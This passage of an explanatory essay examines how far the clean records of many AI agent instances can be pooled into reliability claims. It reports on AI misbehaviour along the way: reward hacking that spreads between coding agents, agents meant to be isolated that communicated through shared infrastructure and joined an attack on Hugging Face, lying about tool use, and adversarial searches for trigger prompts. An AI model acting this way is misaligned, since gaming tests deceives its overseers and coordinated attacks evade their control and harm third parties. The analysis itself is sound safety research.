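The figure of 1.4 applies when every instance answers the same questions, but deployed instances mostly work on different tasks. One may be correcting an invoice while another plans a holiday. If we already know the model's failure rate, learning that the first instance failed barely helps us predict whether the second will.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that the correlation reflects both how much the tasks differ in difficulty and how consistent the agent is. The same model can therefore have a different correlation on another set of tasks.

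What carries over to a deployed fleet depends on how often instances share a task. Suppose that some common cause, such as the morning's news, gives two instances the same task with probability $s$, and that they otherwise draw their tasks independently. If two runs at the same task have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between the two instances' outcomes is

$$\rho_{\text{fleet}} = s\rho$$

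With $\rho$ at 0.68, a million instances all given the same task are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If two instances share a task one time in 1,000, the million are equivalent to about 1,500, and if they share one time in 100,000, to about 128,000. Popular requests that arrive independently do not add to $s$, because they are part of the normal mix of inputs. Estimating $s$ therefore requires the operator's logs, and a test in which every instance answers the same questions cannot measure it.

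Failures on different tasks can have the same cause. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes an agent that failed on 142 of 500 different tasks, even though it was adding lessons from its failures to a written guide. The descriptions of 115 of those failures closely matched that of a later failure, by a measure of textual similarity. If the tasks arrive independently, such repeated failures still count as separate observations, just as a fault shared by controllers can produce independent failures. But a fleet could suffer many failures at once if everybody suddenly needed the kind of task that the model handles badly.

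### Correlation compared with what?

Begin and colleagues count agents as correlated if they fail on the same questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that any such measurement depends on how often one expects independent agents to agree.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they would agree on 58%. Agreement on 90% would suggest strong dependence, but if some questions are easy and others hard, two models with nothing else in common would also agree on more than 58%.

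Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty by using a method from exam scoring, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. They applied it to 72 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and to 451 models' answers to nearly 12,000 harder ones. Most of the correlations that earlier studies had found became much weaker, and some strongly positive ones became slightly negative.

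They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation. One such baseline describes each question by the list of models that answer it correctly. That list determines every model's result, so the baseline fits any data and leaves no correlation to detect.

A second problem is that analysts usually estimate difficulty from the same models they are comparing. If the data include only OpenAI's models, a question that all of them get wrong counts as hard, but if other developers' models are added and get it right, the shared failure looks like a weakness of OpenAI's models. Correlation is therefore hardest to detect when the models are most alike. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline on theoretical grounds and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

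The choice can matter a great deal. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The same outcome is therefore part of every model's error. Imagine two forecasters who pick their probabilities at random between 0 and 1, for events of which half happen. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random forecast a variance of 1/12, so their errors have a correlation of

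$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75$$

although the forecasters have nothing in common. The models may well share biases, but a correlation of 0.77 is not good evidence of it.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured correlation in two ways on the same data. Fifteen open models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers gave about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. After the researchers subtracted each model's average error on each question and the effect of using different prompts in different runs, the remaining correlation was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every model.

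On any given question, the instances therefore answered independently but shared the model's typical error. In the median model, the average of 30 answers had an error only 1.7% lower than a single answer's. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74%. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement among the instances but none of their shared error.

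Prompts also affected how alike teammates were. Teammates always had the same prompt, but for some models the version varied between runs. When the researchers did not account for these differences, the leftover correlation between teammates rose to as much as 0.65. Instances that a customer sets up with the same standing instructions could be alike for the same reason.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found a similar pattern in the card game Hanabi, where copies of one model had to interpret a teammate's behaviour. All the copies were wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, mostly because some teammates were harder to read than others. An estimate based only on that difficulty and the model's accuracy gave 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as one that assumed independence.

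For pooling, the choice of baseline depends largely on the purpose. Someone estimating the failure rate on future tasks learns little from a thirtieth answer to the same question, so shared difficulty has to count as correlation. If every instance draws its own task, the difficulties are also independent and don't make the pooled results less informative. Testing whether instances influence each other requires adjusting for difficulty first, because otherwise two instances that have never communicated could appear to influence each other.

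### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested for such influence directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass that test, which the instructions forbade. Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

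Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' code. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the new one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%).

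Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If the 44% and 2% figures cover both problems, part of the gap between them comes from differences between the problems. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of influence.

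Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, the cheating rate was 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary use.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports similar evidence from agents that researchers had first trained in ways that led them to cheat. The cheating spread from these agents to others through code, shared memory and written plans. Agents based on small open models passed it to agents based on stronger commercial models.

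Influence of this kind breaks the third premise, that the copies' hours are independent evidence, because one agent's cheating makes another's more likely even when the task is fixed and the failure rate is known. It also breaks the second premise, that all copies fail at the same rate. An operator who ran 10,000 agents separately could estimate a cheating rate of 7% very precisely, but that estimate would be too low by a factor of 13 for an agent that reads an accepted cheat.

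### Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate

Instances may influence one another even when their operator believes they can't. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

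The first message on the main board appeared on the evening of 8 July. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by the afternoon of 11 July most of those using the board were taking part in the attack. The agents ran on several models, so they did not need identical weights to take part, but many shared a task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible.

These numbers are approximate. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. That was too many to read without AI agents, which were often unreliable. A small share of the communication was also missing from the data.

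Pooled records can understate the risk of an attack that agents can join together. Suppose an operator had earlier run 30,000 agents with no such attack. At 95% confidence, the pooled upper bound would be one attack per 10,000 agents, or three among the next 30,000. But if those agents had an open channel between them, 700 could join an attack in a few days. Counting those 700 as separate failures would also be misleading, because they would all be part of a single coordinated event.

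The incident violated the third premise, because what one agent did depended on messages from others. It also violated the fifth, that a failure rate per copy answers the question being asked. Even an accurate rate would not have shown that hundreds of agents might act together. Agents run in real isolation could provide no evidence about this, however many hours they ran.

### Inputs that somebody chose

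The zero-failure bound assumes that future inputs come from the same source as past ones. An attacker breaks this assumption by looking for inputs that ordinary users would almost never send, such as a hidden trigger. Searching for a trigger in an AI model is easy because anybody can try different wordings.

Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model do something harmful. Three million ordinary requests without a failure would suggest that the model is safe enough for many purposes. But someone who tries a million random prompts has a 63% chance of finding a harmful one, and a person who learns from each attempt will probably need far fewer. After that, the risk from this attacker depends on $f(d)$, the chance of failure on the prompt they found, rather than on the average over all prompts.

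The model's randomness gives little protection against an adversary's prompt. If the prompt works only one time in ten, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Sending it once to each of a million instances would cause about 100,000 failures. Begin and colleagues point out that agents with correlated errors have predictable blind spots that an adversary can exploit. Spiro compares this to farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field contains the same variety.

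Differences between instances may protect them a little, since models are sensitive to wording and a prompt that works under one set of instructions may fail under another. But an attacker can adapt the prompt, often unobserved. If the weights are available to download, the attacker can run the whole search on their own computer, and the failed attempts never appear in the operator's records.

Testers who imitate attackers provide better evidence than ordinary use does, but their failures don't rule out a successful attack. If 300 independent attempts by skilled testers all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. But at a rate just under 1%, 500 attempts by a real attacker would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one success. The attacker could then reuse the successful attack against every instance until the operator noticed and blocked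 it.

Inputs chosen by attackers violate both the second and the third premise. Instances that attackers target fail more often than the rest, and a prompt that causes one failure is likely to turn up again elsewhere. The failure rate may also rise as the fleet grows, because a larger fleet makes searching for such prompts more worthwhile.

### Does mixing models help?

If instances of one model are too alike, an operator could use several models. Two of the studies measured correlation both between instances of the same model and between different models. The last column shows the largest effective number of agents possible at each correlation, no matter how many agents answer the question.

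| Study | Pair | Correlation | Largest effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Same model | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Begin and colleagues | Different models | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Same model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |

The failures of different models are clearly less alike than those of one model's instances, but they are far from independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team made up only of that mixture's best model.

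In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students separately write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, all from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, which produced 48 programs good enough to test on a million random inputs.

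At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of this came from one mistake in geometry. Three points fit inside a circle of a given size if the smallest circle enclosing them is no larger than that, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest one. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

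Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. That is a useful gain, but the average would have fallen below one if the programs had failed independently at the same rates. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Any group with at least two of those programs fails on all 419, and these shared failures alone account for the average of 131.

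Choosing models for their differences reduces errors a little further. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a text compressor could shrink their responses together, on the theory that models that write alike also fail alike. They formed groups of five models and took each group's majority vote on ten benchmarks. The most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. Tieman and Markou think the gain was modest partly because the models, which came from 20 providers, offered little diversity to choose from.

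Changing the vendor may do less to reduce shared failures than changing the model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to a second. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association between their failures, but choosing one from another vendor did not weaken it significantly further. The 90% probably includes mistakes that the second agent inherited from the first, so it doesn't measure only how alike two instances are.

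Mixing models also reduces the operating experience collected on each one, because different models are different systems and their hours need separate records. If an operator divides a fleet equally among three models, each has a third of the hours, and the upper bound on its failure rate when no failures have been seen is three times as high. But a fault found in only one of the models can stop at most a third of the fleet.

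Using different models does not protect against a cause outside the models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) considers groups of AI reviewers that must approve a risky change to a computer system. One corrupted data source can mislead three different models if they all read it. Under a two-out-of-three rule, three instances of a single model that each check a separate source can withstand one bad source, though they remain exposed to any fault in the model.

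## Stating a reliability claim for millions of AI agents

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that pays its customers' invoices. (The figures here are invented.) The agent's instances handle 2 million invoices a day for 30 days, and nobody finds a serious failure, which the company defines as a payment to the wrong account. The company wants to base a reliability claim on this record.

### Four bounds from one clean month

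The month adds up to 60 million tasks. Dividing 2.996 by that gives a zero-failure bound of 5 failures per 100 million tasks.

This treats the tasks as independent. But the 60 million came from 20,000 customers with 3,000 invoices each, and one customer's invoices tend to look alike. If the outcomes of two tasks from the same customer have a correlation ρ of 0.01, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{60{,}000{,}000}{1 + 2{,}999 \times 0.01} \approx 1.94 \text{ million}$$

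and the bound rises 31-fold, to about 1.5 failures per million tasks.

The adjustment is only approximate, and the company has to guess ρ because it can't be estimated from a record with no failures. But the formula works well in one plausible case. Suppose the agent never fails for most customers but gets 1% of tasks wrong for a few with an unusual invoice layout. ρ is then about 0.01. Any such customer would almost certainly have had a failure within 3,000 tasks, so a month with no failures implies that they make up at most 3 in 20,000 customers. The average failure rate is then at most 3/20,000 × 1%, or 1.5 per million, which agrees with the formula.

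After the month's operation, it is almost certain that none of the current 20,000 customers has an unusual layout. The bound of 5 per 100 million still applies to their average as long as they keep sending the same mix of invoices. The higher figure matters for new customers and for existing ones who change what they send.

Counting customers instead of tasks removes the need for ρ. If 20,000 customers each went a month without a serious failure, then at 95% confidence fewer than 1.5 in 10,000 similar customers will have one in a month, however their failures cluster.

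For an event that strikes every instance at once, only the 30 days count as evidence, and they support a rate of less than one in ten days. The per-task bound of 5 failures per 100 million allows the same frequency, since at 2 million tasks a day it also comes to one failure every ten days. But an event that strikes every instance could misdirect all the payments that day, rather than just one.

| Claim at 95% confidence | What it assumes | Decision it can inform |
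|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 failures per 100 million tasks | Same customers, same mix of invoices, separate failures | How many errors to budget for next month |
| Fewer than about 1.5 failures per million tasks | ρ is 0.01 | How many errors to expect from new business |
| Fewer than 1.5 in 10,000 customers affected per month | Customers are independent, and new ones resemble old ones | Whether a new customer needs its own checks |
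| Less than one fleet-wide failure in ten days | Future days resemble these 30 | How much backup to keep ready |

All four cover only failures that somebody notices. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to find more of them by looking for signs of trouble in how users respond. The company could also check a sample thoroughly, for example by comparing 100 invoices from each customer with bank records. This would cover only a thirtieth of the tasks, but with ρ at 0.01 the sample's effective size would be about a million, more than half the effective size of all 60 million tasks.

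### What the claim has to specify

A usable version of the claim might read:

> From 1 to 30 September, version 4.2 of the agent paid 60 million invoices for 20,000 retail businesses. It ran on our servers, used the instructions dated 25 August, and could schedule payments but not edit account details. Each task began with an empty memory and took less than ten minutes. We compared the payments with bank records and found none to a wrong account.

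Each detail limits what the record covers. If the company had rewritten the instructions on 16 September, it would have two records, each covering 15 days and 30 million tasks. For the current instructions, the bound per task would double to 10 per 100 million, and the bound on fleet-wide failures would rise to one in five days. A customer that reaches the same model through a cloud provider has no record until somebody compares the two platforms. A customer that wants the agent to edit account details, or to manage a supplier relationship for a month, also has no record.

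The dates show which events the fleet has been through. September includes a quarter-end but no year-end or leap day. The company should also define a serious failure before it looks at the results, because it will be tempted to reclassify an awkward case afterwards.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Before release, a developer may have only 1,000 test tasks. If none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per 1,000, which would allow 6,000 failures a day in a fleet that handles 2 million tasks a day.

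In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from a test that finds no failures. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, the $f(d)$ of earlier sections, instead of recording only whether it did so in a single trial. A prompt that produces the behaviour one time in 10,000 will probably look harmless in a single trial, but a tester can still measure its probability by running it many times or, for a specific output, by calculating the probability from the model's word probabilities.

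Most of the risk usually comes from the few worst prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

with constants $c$ and $k$ that they fitted to the ten worst prompts in the test. Suppose, for example, that the worst prompt in 100 works one time in a million and the worst in 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then work about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60.

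The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used small sets of prompts to predict the worst prompts in large sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their forecasts of the worst prompt, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time. They also gave a model different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average forecast error on those questions was 5 percentage points.

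The method allows some inputs to be riskier than others, because it models how much the risk varies. But the test prompts must come from the same source as the prompts in use, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the source changes or an attacker adapts. They also acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. A thousand prompts written in June, for example, contain no information about a fault that depends on a date in December. Jones and colleagues' longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. They expect the method to work for larger multiples, but the invoice company's 60 million tasks would be 60,000 times as many as 1,000 tests.

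A developer might prefer to see examples of a rare failure before release. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of generating realistic examples. No earlier training method did better than a plain baseline, which samples from the model until real examples appear and then trains a copy of the model on them. For a failure that occurs once in a million tasks, this baseline needs about a million samples to find each example.

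### Replaying real conversations on a new model

OpenAI draws its test inputs from actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write another. An AI grader checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

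The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four models released in succession, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who had allowed this use of their data, and they excluded business accounts and anything with an attached file. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after its release but before looking at the results. The table shows the two most accurate and two least accurate forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

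| Misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last of these means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the calculation as a search. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts for all the models were off by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, a forecast that assumed no change in behaviour from its predecessor was about as accurate on average, but the replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by half or more.

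To find the source of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The weights and inputs were the same, but the rates still differed from those in real use, and these differences accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the cause was the software that produced the replies, which differed from the software that served customers. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even when copies have identical weights, records from a laboratory's test servers and its public service may therefore not belong in the same total.

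The assumption of a constant failure rate also looks doubtful. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the standing instructions may have caused some of this variation. A model's name isn't enough to identify a failure rate, which is another reason to include dates in a claim.

Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds. A kind expected to appear 20 times has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the chance of missing at least one of ten such kinds is at most 5%. The audit found nothing new, so they could conclude that any new kind was rarer than 20 in 700,000, or about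 one in 35,000. The ordinary zero-failure bound would be nearly seven times lower, but it would require the audit to recognise a new kind from a single example.

This calculation assumes that the replies are independent. If a new misbehaviour always appeared in the sample in clumps of ten, the threshold would be about one in 13,000. A random sample from traffic as large as ChatGPT's will seldom include the same user many times, so such clumps are probably rare. But all 700,000 replies came from one two-week window, so they provide only 14 days of evidence about misbehaviour that breaks out everywhere at once.

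Agents are harder to replay, because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed, and an untested model should not act on live systems. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent, another model imitated the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real run 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. Replaying GPT-5.4 this way gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. But the runs came from OpenAI's own employees, and each replay covered only the last turn, so the results are weaker evidence about customers' use or about a week of unbroken work.

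A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem the makers of industrial controllers never faced. Its hours on test and hours in service then come, in effect, from two different systems. Replaying real inputs addresses this problem. An AI judge classified at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

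The inputs still have to resemble future ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a modest increase for inputs that old. That result covers only chat and fairly common misbehaviour. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate a hundred times the invoice company's lowest bound.

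### What shared weights are worth

The best argument for pooling agents' records is that the instances share their weights, which makes one instance's record more direct evidence about the next instance than one worker's record is about another worker. If 100 bookkeepers each work for a year without a serious mistake, the next one hired will be a different person from any of them, and up to 3% of such people might make a serious mistake in their first year. Longer records from the same 100 people would hardly lower that figure. A new instance of the invoice agent has the same weights as the others, so if the rest of the setup is also the same, only the customer is new.

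Developers can also replay a fleet's inputs on its successor, as OpenAI did. This is much faster than having a new bookkeeper redo a predecessor's year of work. The old model's clean record doesn't carry over to the new model, but replaying the inputs replaces some of the evidence lost in the update.

Replay doesn't help much with shared triggers, because a set of old prompts doesn't recreate a power cut or a bad configuration file. A fleet needs time in service to measure these failures, and models are replaced too quickly to get much. The four models in OpenAI's study arrived within about eight months. If a company replaces its model every two months, each model collects at most 60 days, which would support an upper bound of one fleet-wide failure every 20 days if none occurred. Showing a rate below one a year would take three years without a fleet-wide failure. That would span 18 models,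 and the company would have to argue that all 18 were equally exposed. This argument might work for faults in the network or the payment system, which stay the same through each update, but hardly for faults in the models.

Tasks also change. People give a more capable model harder work and more permissions, so the inputs may change most when the model changes. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do.

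On balance, shared weights justify pooling operating experience across copies of one version to estimate how often they fail separately on familiar tasks. But shared weights also make simultaneous failures more likely, because identical copies could all misread the same invoice on the same morning, which 100 human bookkeepers are unlikely to do.

### Insuring linked losses

An insurer has to price this difference. Suppose it covers 20,000 companies, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI failure. The insurer expects to pay $20 million a year. If the losses are independent, $35 million is enough in all but about one year in 1,000. Now suppose the losses come only from an event that happens once in 50 years on average and causes 1,000 of the companies to lose $1 million each. The expected cost is still $20 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion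 when the event happens.

The insurance broker Aon warned in November 2026 that reliance on AI could expose insurers to systemic risks, including failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Later that month, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a study of the same problem. They expect losses to spread in two ways (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). *Concentration* means that many companies rely on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure, so one disruption reaches them all. *Correlation* means that apparently separate systems have similar data, design or decision logic and make similar mistakes, even without a common provider.

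Correlation is harder for an insurer to see, because the losses may arrive as scattered complaints and lawsuits over many months. The study sorts risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread:

- limited losses with understandable causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover
- risks with identifiable causes that can hit many companies at once
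- errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable
- systemic risks whose scale and causes hardly anyone can determine in advance

The invoice company's bounds per task and per customer would help an insurer price the first zone, but its bound of one fleet-wide failure in ten days is far too weak for pricing the second or fourth.

The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it is better evidence of what insurers worry about than of how often linked losses occur. Its main example of a shared dependency is the 2024 CrowdStrike update, which did not directly involve AI.

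An insurer that cannot price a widespread event can limit what it pays for such events or exclude them from coverage. The study treats new exclusions, lower limits and rising premiums as early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable, and suggests that the largest losses may need schemes shared with governments, like those for terrorism. Exclusions did not yet seem to be the usual response in August 2026. Insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market split over coverage, with no clear standard and many policies that do not mention AI.

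Such policies also distort the insurers' own pooled records. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* that Allianz Commercial believes confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure, because other losses are hidden in cyber, directors' and general liability policies. An insurer that counts only claims labelled "AI" would underestimate the failure rate, just as a supplier would if its customers didn't report failures.

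### Releasing a new version in stages

Suppose the invoice company has a new version that sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. If it switches the whole fleet over at once, it should expect 200 wrong payments on the first day. If it starts with 1% of the tasks, it should expect two, and it has an 86% chance of seeing at least one. Staged release can therefore find common faults with little damage, provided that each stage lasts longer than the company takes to notice a failure. But it finds rare faults slowly. If the new version fails once in ten million tasks, a month at 1% has only a 6% chance of revealing the fault.

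Running a new version on a small part of the fleet gives as many days of evidence about shared triggers as running it on the whole fleet, because 1% of the fleet goes through the same dates and power cuts as the rest. The company might run the new version on 1% of tasks for ten days, 10% for the next ten and all of them for the last ten. The new version would then handle 22 million tasks instead of 60 million, so the bound on failures per task would be nearly three times as high, but the bound on fleet-wide failures would still be one in ten days. A trigger that struck during the first stage would also stop only 1% of the work.

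A small rollout stage can't reveal problems that occur only at full scale. A thousand robotaxis overwhelmed a team of remote workers who could have handled a few, and agents that copy one another's behaviour have fewer agents to copy in a small group. An attacker may also wait until the new version is deployed everywhere. The customers in the first stage should be a random sample, since volunteers and the company's own staff may use the agent differently from other customers.

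Developers nevertheless often start with their own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company first released for limited internal use. During that use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and reviewers judged the rest to be low in severity.

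The company then restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since redeployment began "several weeks ago". If that means four weeks, the record supports an upper bound of about one such event every nine days, regardless of how many runs the staff started. The record covers the improved model running with its monitor, so it is weak evidence about the same model without one. Before this period, the stage had already served its main purpose by exposing, while few people were using the model, failures that nobody had thought to test for.

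### Keeping an older version running

The invoice company could permanently leave a tenth of its tasks on the previous version, so that a fault that exists only in the new version cannot stop everything. The new version would still get 90% of the hours, and the bound on its failures per task would rise by only 11%. The old version also has the longer record. If it ran for 90 clean days before the new one arrived and both then ran cleanly for 30 more, the bound on fleet-wide failures is one in 40 days for the old version and one in ten days for the new.

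The old version can take over the rest of the work only if the company has enough servers ready for it. Otherwise, it can handle only 200,000 of the 2 million invoices customers send each day. The Zurich study recommends that companies test whether they can switch to an alternative during a disruption, and a test at full load would reveal the shortage.

A fallback also doesn't help when both versions have the same fault, and successive models often share faults. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues still found it in GPT-5.2, at 11 per 100,000 replies, and in GPT-5.4, at 35. Going back from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.2 would have cut the rate by about two-thirds but not removed the problem.

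A model from another developer may differ more, but it can still depend on the same data or infrastructure, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. The invoice company's safest fallback for urgent payments may be one without an AI model, such as a fixed list of approved accounts and a few people who can authorise payments by hand.
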